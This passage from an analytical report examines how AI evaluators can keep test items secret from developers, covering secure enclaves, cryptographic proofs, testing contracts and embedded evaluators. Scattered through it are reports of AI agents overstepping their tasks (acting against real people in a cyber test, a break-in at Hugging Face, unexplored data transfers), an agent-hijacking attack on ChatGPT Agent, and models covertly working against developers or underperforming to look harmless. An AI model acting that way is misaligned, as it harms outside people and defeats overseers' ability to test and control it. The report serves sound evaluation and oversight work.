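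The paper is also too confident about physical access. It states that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by inspecting the memory chips, but researchers published practical attacks in 2025 that do this. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that an attacker fits a device between the machine and its memory modules. The attacks work because current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. On Intel's TDX, the type of enclave in the pilot, an attacker can also steal the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge them. A full repair needs new hardware, which Sakurai does not expect soon. Until then, an enclave's secrecy depends partly on the physical security of the building that houses it.

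Sakurai proposes that organisations issue certificates for the machines they manage. A customer could then confirm that an enclave is in a well-guarded data centre and not on a machine in an attacker's possession. This would help most customers of a large cloud company, but not AVERI, because a certificate from Google would only confirm that the machine was held by the company AVERI wanted to keep out. An enclave in another company's data centre, as in the 2024 test, would better protect an evaluator in this position, but the developer would then have to trust that company with its weights.

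Running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves would make the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Audits* that one broken enclave is enough to leak the sensitive data. Suppose each of two enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. Forging a matching result on both would require both to be compromised, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. But the test leaks if either is compromised, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

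There is no evidence that Google read the prompts, and the pilot made an accidental leak much less likely. An ordinary API may log prompts by default, whereas a leak from the enclave would probably have required a serious bug or a deliberate act, such as adding hidden code to send the prompts out or attacking the machine. This is a large improvement for an evaluator that mainly fears carelessness, but less reassuring for one that suspects the developer of cheating.

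The seven steps also do not ensure that the tested model is the one customers use, because a developer could load a safer version into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' design therefore uses a signed public record that links hashes of the model, the test and the result. The developer later runs the released model in an enclave too, and users can check that its hash matches the record. This check would work only for models that developers serve from enclaves.

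### Speed and paperwork

Trask and colleagues say that secure hardware slows computing by less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure in the pilot. Two newer sets of measurements suggest that it is realistic for ordinary tests. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report tests by their own company, Confidential.ai, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report measurements by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that used enclaves from the company Tinfoil, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Confidential.ai and Tinfoil both have a commercial interest in the technology.

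| Task | Slowdown in an enclave | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia B200 GPUs | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model on eight B200 GPUs | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a model on eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 744-billion-parameter model on eight H200 GPUs, normal use | 6.7% | Pour Demain |
| The same model while the evaluator reads its internal activity | 33.4% | Pour Demain |

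Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. The GPU calculates at full speed, but each instruction from the processor crosses an encrypted link, which raised the time to send one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulation that sent 181 separate instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long in the enclave. When the GPU recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single instruction, the slowdown fell to 4%. Poorly configured systems lost 30% to 40% of their speed.

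This also explains the last row of the table, for which Pour Demain copied out the model's internal activity as it worked. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the copying tool can't run during a replay, so the processor had to send every instruction separately. A slowdown of a third is tolerable for a test that wouldn't otherwise happen. Developers rarely let outsiders look inside their models because they fear losing the weights. An enclave could let evaluators run approved measurements without letting them take the weights. The developer would still have to limit how much internal data left the enclave, since enough of it could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

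Older designs were much slower. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave's memory.

According to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. Each side needs lawyers to approve the arrangement and engineers who can spot a leak in someone else's code. Evaluators often get only days with a model before its release, so a review that takes weeks would come too late. The two sides could do most of this work in advance by agreeing on a standard program and reviewing only the changes for each new model. Participants in both pilots wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets people see that a connection is secure without reading the certificates.

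### Tests that fit badly in an enclave

The pilot was an easy case because the evaluators had a fixed list of prompts, the model answered them, and nothing else had to enter or leave the enclave.

An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, needs tools such as a web browser and a command line. Each tool adds code for both sides to review, and internet access could let either side's secrets leak. Some tests also need people to watch them. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in a cyberattack test had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since restricted that access and introduced real-time monitoring. If an enclave returned only a final score,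 nobody could intervene during the test. The evaluator could watch through an encrypted live feed, but if the developer watched too, it would see the tasks.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help contain a dangerous model, because if the model altered its own software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the fingerprints they describe record the software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep checking the software during the test to catch a later change.

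Human red-teamers choose each prompt in response to the model's last answer, so neither side can approve the whole test in advance. The two sides could instead approve a simple chat program that passes messages between the tester and the model. This would hide the conversation from the developer but also switch off the developer's abuse monitoring, so a tester could use the unguarded model for real harm or collect thousands of answers to train a copy of it. The chat program could limit the number of messages and run an agreed misuse check inside the enclave, then report to the developer only whether the testers had stayed within the rules. That would give the developer the assurance it wants from a session log without revealing the prompts. The published pilots did not try this.

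Very large models don't fit on one machine. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3,000 gigabytes. A machine with eight B200 GPUs has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model would need at least three of them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted transfers between machines, which they consider harder than transfers within one. Using more machines also gives an observer more traffic to study. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model even if the messages stayed secret.

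The results can also reveal the test, even when the enclave works perfectly. Suppose a developer sees only the total score on a secret test of 200 questions, and its model gets 160 right. The developer then submits a version that is identical except that it refuses every chemistry question, and the score drops to 130. The developer now knows that at least 30 of the questions are about chemistry. By repeating this with other subjects, it could learn what most of the test covers without seeing a question. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of runs, withholding the score until the model's release, or rounding it heavily.

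The hardware also can't keep secret what people already know. AILuminate's hazard categories and practice prompts are public, so a developer can tune a model to them even if the official prompts stay secret. An evaluator's staff can still describe a prompt to a friend. And if the evaluator tells the developer which attacks worked so that it can fix the weaknesses, the developer learns those attacks.

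### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted intermediaries

Researchers have proposed other ways to test a model without exposing its weights, but they protect different people's secrets.

| Approach | Developer's weights | Evaluator's test | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Hidden from the evaluator | Hidden from the developer | The chip manufacturer, the code and whoever guards the machine |
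| Zero-knowledge proof, as proposed so far | Hidden from the evaluator | Visible to the developer | The cryptography |
| Trusted intermediary | Hidden from the evaluator but not the intermediary | Hidden from the developer but not the intermediary | The intermediary |

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Maya is colour-blind and has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Tom wants to prove to her that the balls are different colours. Maya puts them behind her back, randomly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and Tom says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Maya can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know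 which ball is red.

In an AI audit, the developer would run the test itself and publish a mathematical proof that the score came from a particular model. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer or data centre. But the developer has to run the model on the test items, and Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals of this kind from 2024 both assume the developer can see the whole audit. The method therefore suits public tests, where only the model is secret. It is also slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe one system for proving a model's outputs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

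Cryptography might one day protect the evaluator too, for example by proving that a developer had not logged the evaluator's prompts. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on this in 2025. The absence of logging is hard to prove because a proof about one computation doesn't rule out a copy of the prompts made elsewhere.

A trusted intermediary needs no new technology. This neutral organisation would receive both the model and the test, run the evaluation and tell each side only what it needed to know. It could also handle tests that work poorly in an enclave, because its staff could watch an agent, improvise attacks and judge whether a tester had broken the rules.

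The difficulty is finding an organisation that both sides trust. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers would have to give up some control over the process, and that the intermediary would have to be unbiased. The intermediary would also hold the secrets of everyone who used it, making it a more attractive target than METR was in 2026. The problem is worse between rival countries. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers could agree on such a body.

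Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that would replace the intermediary. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in and out. The device would erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. This design is meant to resist the kind of physical attack that threatens today's enclaves, but it would need years of development, and early versions might be less secure.

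Some questions about a model can't be settled by an automatic check. For these, Petrie and colleagues suggest a human inspector who examines the records in a controlled room and can take away only what they remember. The developer's staff would watch to make sure the inspector didn't collect more than necessary. That protects the developer, but the staff would also learn what the evaluator was looking for.

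An evaluator and a developer could also combine the two approaches by having a neutral organisation host the enclave. The host would guard the machine but could not read its contents in normal operation, so both parties would need to trust it much less than an intermediary that held the weights and the test in readable form. The host would also keep the developer's staff away from the hardware, which Google's pilot did not do.

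## Contracts and evaluators who work inside the developer

A test needs a legal agreement even if it runs in a secure enclave. Most tests don't use an enclave, so the contract has to stop the developer from keeping the evaluator's test items, training on them or blocking the report. In autumn 2026, some evaluators also began working in developers' offices and on developers' machines, which exposes much more of the evaluators' methods.

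### What a testing contract has to settle

Suppose an evaluator brings 300 test items to a job and its staff write 40 more while testing an unreleased model. Contracts usually let each side keep what it brought, and lawyers negotiate who owns what the work produces. If the contract gives the 40 new items to the developer, the evaluator may need the developer's permission to use them on a competitor's model.

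OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers, which favour OpenAI. They count the tester's "work product" and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information. Testers may use this information only for their OpenAI work and for noncommercial research and education, and they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. On a plain reading, a tester who discovered an attack on an unreleased OpenAI model could not use it in paid work for another developer.

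The evaluator can still use the 300 older items elsewhere, because the definition excludes information that the evaluator can show it already had. But none of the excerpts restricts what OpenAI may do with those items. The full contract may bind OpenAI too, since one excerpt uses the neutral terms "disclosing party" and "receiving party". Under that excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years unless the information is a trade secret, which may be too soon for a held-out set that takes years to build.

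An evaluator that wanted to protect its own test would need terms like these:

| Question | Terms that would protect the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Who owns the test items? | The evaluator, including items its staff write during the job |
| What may the developer use them for? | Running the test and repairing reported failures, but not training, tuning or designing its own tests |
| How long may it keep them? | Until a fixed date, after which it deletes all copies, including those in logs, backups and support tickets |
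| Who may see them? | Named staff who do not work on training or safeguards |
| Who controls the report? | The evaluator, though the developer may remove its own secrets by a deadline |
| What happens when the relationship ends? | The duties continue, even if another company buys either party |

A developer could realistically buy an evaluator, and would then get its methods and staff, including anything other evaluators had shared with it in confidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, and it is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

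The contract should also specify the consequences if the developer breaks it. A court would have trouble calculating damages for a compromised test, so the two sides could agree on a sum in advance, such as the cost of writing replacement items. The evaluator would still have to prove the breach, which is hard when the developer holds the logs.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a developer can get access to a test by paying for it. The research group Epoch AI announced this collection of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known.

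Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's staff said that their contract had prevented them from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch was still preparing a held-out set of about 50 problems, for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI had therefore measured the 25% score itself, on problems it could already see.

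There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but this doesn't show that a leak inflated the earlier score. The released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed.

A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only a large leak. Suppose a model's true score is 25% and the developer has seen the solutions to 240 other problems. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets is:

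√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 240 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.067

The gap would have to be about 13 percentage points before an evaluator could be reasonably confident that it wasn't due to chance, so training on the known problems could raise the score on them from 25% to 33% without anyone noticing.

Withholding only the solutions also becomes less effective as models improve, because a developer that has the questions could run a strong model on each one many times and train on the most common answer. Epoch later added a harder tier of 50 problems and kept both the questions and the solutions for 20 of them from OpenAI. This protects those problems better, but a comparison based on 20 problems is even less precise. Under the terms Epoch described in 2025, OpenAI still owned the original 300 problems.

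A developer can fund a test without owning it, for example through a grant that leaves the questions with the evaluator and gives the developer only its own model's results. The contract should also let the evaluator name its funder from the start, so that contributors can decide whether to take part and readers know who has seen the questions.

### The first embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

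The main argument for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened well before a model reached its final version. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that a model may do harm inside the company before its release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider with only API access can't see.

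Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-person team equipment and workspace. Anthropic describes the access as "employee-like". It wants evaluators to see information that it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

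OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation |
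| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |

These arrangements are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's. Starting in early December, they have six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal tests, and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, also with limited access.

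Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that standards are lacking and that nobody has settled how to fund the work.

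Unlike regulators, embedded evaluators also can't stay when the developer wants them out. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. The bank comparison is weak here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

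### Who controls the report

News coverage of the Anthropic agreement emphasised that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This is true, but Anthropic had much more control over the evidence than over the conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and its report includes a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

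Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the unredacted report to a committee of British MPs who had asked about the redactions. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where its evidence matters most.

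Anthropic did allow criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same redaction terms applied to this review, and such terms can leave the public unable to check an evaluator's conclusions even when the developer keeps its promise not to suppress unwelcome ones.

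OpenAI's terms have loosened since its 2025 contracts, at least for some evaluators:

| Agreement | Developer's control | What the evaluator may disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | OpenAI must approve publications in writing | The contract terms are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
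| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Whether a right to "request" redactions is weaker than a right to approve a report depends on who settles disagreements. Transluce can take a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore appeal above the staff whose work it is judging, but the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, not an outside body.

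The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to get around. Transluce will test at least one such model, and embedding evaluators with the developer is supposed to help them find problems before release. If the most worrying result came from that model, the board committee would hear about it, but the ban would keep it from the public.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

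An evaluator can also hold back without a contract requiring it. In the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made minor edits in response. It disclosed that a company had redacted or anonymised facts about itself only when METR considered this highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

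Readers can judge redactions better if someone independent has read the redacted text. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 when reviewing it, and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. An embedded evaluator can't provide this independent check on a report it helped write, but the developer could let a second evaluator read the unredacted version.

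Advance review also shows the developer how the evaluator works. If a draft explains a new attack in detail, the developer learns the attack before publication, and perhaps before the evaluator has tried it on anyone else's model. The evaluator can leave reusable test items and unpublished techniques out of the draft, because the developer doesn't need them to check for its own secrets.

### What the evaluator gives away

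An embedded evaluator can see far more than an outside tester, but the developer can also see more of what the evaluator does. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model hid copies of its work during training. An outside tester could only build a scenario and see whether the model did this again, while an embedded evaluator could search the training transcripts for past cases. But if the evaluator runs the search on the developer's system, the system may log the search terms, and anyone who reads the log will learn what the evaluator suspects.

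Requests for access can also reveal an evaluator's interests. If Transluce asks for the records of one particular test, OpenAI can guess where Transluce thinks the weakness lies. Similarly, Apollo needs OpenAI to formally confirm an employee's remark, and asking for that confirmation reveals both what the employee said and what Apollo may publish. An evaluator could make its interests less obvious by asking for a broad set of records at the start and narrowing the search later, though developers would probably resist handing over more than necessary.

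The harm from exposing an evaluator's method to the developer depends on the method. If a developer learns how METR plans to search records of a model's past behavior, it can't change that behavior, although it could delete or withhold some of the records. If METR asked OpenAI to preserve a complete copy before the search began, exposing the search terms would do little harm to that assessment. Exposure does more harm to a test that gives a model new prompts.

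Embedded access could also help an evaluator check whether its secret test items have leaked into the training data. The evaluator could hash each eight-word sequence in those items, then have a program hash the training text the same way and look for matches. The developer would see hashes instead of questions, and a match would point only to text it already had. The search would miss paraphrased questions, and the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had shown it all the data.

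### Devices, rooms, monitoring and contacts

Several features of the published agreements could protect an evaluator's methods, but they exist mainly to protect the developer's information.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators or developers have documented | What could also protect the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Anthropic supplies equipment to METR, and OpenAI supplies on-site devices to Transluce | A second device, owned by the evaluator, for test items and notes |
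| Workspace | Both developers provide workspace | A locked room that the developer's research staff cannot enter |
| Monitoring | Transluce's published terms set no limit on it | A rule that only security staff may read activity logs |
| Contacts | OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to, and Transluce has a point of contact | Contacts who do not work on training or safeguards |
| Evaluator's tools | Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models | Running these in an enclave, or using only tests it is ready to retire |

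Using separate devices for planning and testing would help most. Companies usually manage the laptops they issue, and their software can often record which programs run and which files people open. An evaluator that planned its tests on such a laptop would be keeping its method on the developer's property. It could instead plan on its own device and transfer only the necessary prompts to the developer's machine. The developer would want to prevent anything from being copied back, so the evaluator's device might have to stay outside the room where staff view the model.

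When the job ends, the evaluator returns the developer's laptop, which still holds the evaluator's search history, notes and half-finished scripts. The contract should specify who erases them, when, and what happens to backups. If the law or the developer's security policy requires the developer to keep some records, it could encrypt them so that reading them requires a key from the evaluator as well as its own.

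A private room mainly prevents casual leaks, such as a passing engineer seeing a whiteboard. It doesn't protect against software on the machines inside, and it could make staff less likely to stop by and mention a problem the evaluator hadn't thought of. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

A complete ban on monitoring is unrealistic, because the developer has to know if someone is copying its model's weights. The contract could separate security from research by having a small security team watch for large transfers and unusual logins, and open the content of the evaluator's work only after an alert. The evaluator could receive a record each time the team opened its work. Anthropic already restricts and records its reviewers' access to retained customer conversations, so a similar control for evaluators seems feasible.

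When an evaluator has pre-approved contacts, fewer people learn its questions, but it also hears less. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. A worried employee might decide not to approach Apollo, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps when the evaluator knows whom to ask for, but not when the employee is the only one who knows about the problem.

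An evaluator could also split its staff into two teams, one working inside the developer and the other preparing secret tests outside and running them through an ordinary connection. The embedded team wouldn't see the test items until testing ended, so it couldn't leave them on a company laptop or mention them to a contact. This would need more people than many evaluators have, and the outside team would lose some of the insight that makes embedding valuable.

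### Open methods and secret tests

In an open letter published on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for conditions that go well beyond OpenAI's pilots. It wants evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and full editorial control. It also says developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. The Forum wants each developer to embed several organisations and encourage them to explain where they disagree.

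The letter points to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, as one way to put such conditions into practice. It lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early adopters. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Readers can then see which restrictions applied and compare agreements, though documenting the terms doesn't improve them. In the FrontierMath case, such documentation would have revealed OpenAI's access to the problems before o3's score came out.

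Apollo has a narrower minimum. It treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the pilot. Even if Apollo can't publish a piece of evidence, it can say that the evidence is missing and how much that matters. This helps keep readers from mistaking a partial report for a complete one, without requiring either side to reveal its secrets.

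The Forum's letter goes further by calling for open methods and findings. It allows only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, security and public safety. A dangerous biology question could qualify, but it is less clear that a harmless test item would if the evaluator only wanted to reuse it the next year.

The case for openness is strong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, so the methods need criticism from people outside the evaluation. But Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published tests. Keeping some test items secret helps with this, although it makes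 outside criticism harder.

An evaluator can publish much about a test without revealing the next one. It can describe what it measured, how many items it used, how it scored them, how often its graders disagreed and what access it had, and it can include a few examples it no longer needs. It can keep the remaining items secret until a stated date, as the letter asks developers to do with their redactions. This works less well for attack techniques, because a clear description may reveal the technique itself. The evaluator could name only the general type of attack at first and publish the details once it had stopped using that technique in tests.

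## What to tell the developer, and when

A developer sometimes needs the details of a test sooner than readers of a published report do, because it has to set the test up, respond if something goes wrong and fix the weaknesses the evaluator finds. Each task requires different information, so the evaluator can disclose its secrets in stages and keep some of them permanently.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says a developer may bring in outsiders to check its own tests, to supply expertise it lacks, or to examine its safety claims with independent methods. The first two kinds of assessment involve few secrets, because the developer already knows the tests or will use them itself. For example, when METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on its gpt-oss models in 2025, it published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Secrecy matters most when assessors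 use independent methods, and the Forum accepts that they choose those methods themselves.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and builds a simulated hospital network to find out. It could divide its information like this:

| Stage | What the developer learns | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The subject is cyberattacks. The test takes ten days, needs a model without safeguards and should stay off real networks. | That the target is a hospital, the weaknesses planted in its network, and the scoring rules |
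| During the test | An agent has reached a real server. The evaluator gives the time, the account and the server's address. | All tasks that played no part in the incident |
| After the test | How often the model succeeded, which steps it managed, full records of a few tasks, and the limits of the evidence | The other tasks, and techniques the evaluator plans to use again |

### Before the test

The developer needs the dates, the model version, the expected number of requests and a list of any tools the model will use. It also needs a rough idea of the subject, partly for legal reasons. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warns that red-teaming for national security risks could cause legal trouble if a model produced legally controlled information.

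Testers usually need permission to break the developer's ordinary terms of use. Bucknall and colleagues call this a safe harbour, which lets testers work without fear of punishment. The evaluator can define its limits by listing what testers will not do, such as contacting real people, which reveals little about their methods. The evaluator can also ask for a model with all its safeguards switched off, so that the developer can't tell from the request which ones matter to the test. But a developer may be less willing to grant such a broad request.

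### The ARC audit and the case for openness

Anthropic has made the best-known case for telling developers more. ARC, METR's predecessor, tested whether Anthropic's models could do things such as gather resources, copy themselves or become hard to shut down. Anthropic expected the audit to be straightforward but had to provide full-time help, which took staff away from its own tests. ARC also withheld details of its approach, as auditors usually do, and Anthropic's staff concluded that this made the audit less effective.

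One argument against keeping test methods from the developer is that getting a model to perform near the limit of its abilities is a research problem in itself, and most people with the relevant expertise work at AI companies. If secrecy prevents those people from helping, testers may use poor prompts, and a dangerous model can then fail the tasks and look harmless.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They reply that developers can instead give evaluators more access and tell them more about the model. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering things the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think the extra independence may well be worth it.

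Anthropic's experience with HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University, also supports this reply. HELM prompted every company's models in the same way. Anthropic had trained Claude on a particular conversation format, and without it the model sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers, so HELM's results were misleading. A developer can explain the right format to an evaluator without seeing any test questions.

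The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the company staff who have the most experience of evaluating the model. These staff would explain how to bring out the model's abilities, describe its safeguards and share the company's own test results. AISI has since reported that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), British and American government testers had access to its systems at several stages of development. Repeated access gives testers more time to learn how a company's models behave.

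The reply has a weakness, because developers can't list everything they know. An engineer watching a model fail may notice within a minute that the testing software is cutting off half the model's output, but might never think to mention this risk in a briefing beforehand.

An evaluator can get some of this help by giving the developer practice tasks that it doesn't mind revealing. The developer's engineers would look for the prompts and settings that perform best on those tasks, then hand them over for the evaluator to use on the secret tasks. A developer that hoped for a low score might not try very hard, so the evaluator should also write its own prompts and use whichever set works better.

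### Urgent hazards during the test

Most findings can wait until the end of a test, but a few can't because people could be harmed in the meantime. The evaluator should contact the developer at once if a model acts on real computer systems, or if an attack works on a product that people already use.

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and it worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

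On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during cyber evaluations involving OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, AISI stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. AISI also shared details with OpenAI. The next day another evaluator, Irregular, notified OpenAI of an incident during hacking exercises.

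In an emergency like this, the developer first needs to know what the model did, when, and from which account. It will probably also ask for the full transcript, which contains the task. The evaluator should share the transcript if it could help limit the harm, and then retire that task. The other tasks can stay secret. The two sides can save time by agreeing beforehand on what counts as urgent and whom to call.

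If the developer repairs the model during the test, the evaluator is no longer testing the same model, so it should report the results from before and after the repair separately. To do this, it needs to know when the version changes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that the evaluator could see the change without learning anything about the model's design.

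### Evidence for judging the findings

After the test, the developer has to decide whether to believe the findings. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to document their approach clearly, report results comprehensively, explain what the results mean for safety and be open about uncertainty. It also wants them to give an overall judgement as well as a list of failures, and to make recommendations that developers can act on.

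A developer might take "comprehensive" to mean every prompt. An evaluator could instead report the results for each type of task, with the number of attempts and the settings it used. It could also include complete transcripts of some randomly chosen tasks so that the developer can check the grading. If the evaluator had graded 10% of its tasks wrongly, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one mistake. The evaluator would have to retire those 20 tasks but could keep the rest.

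AISI likewise wants companies to be able to trust its results and fix problems without learning its full method. It says it still has to work out with them how much to share. It also says that evaluators need to be able to protect their tests, for example with a guarantee that the developer won't log them.

AISI was also still working out how to tell developers about findings that might concern national security. Anthropic, as a developer, describes the same difficulty. Some tests need red-teamers with security clearances, who may not be able to discuss their findings outside classified settings, so the developer might know that its model had failed without knowing how to fix it.

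### How reporting an attack uses it up

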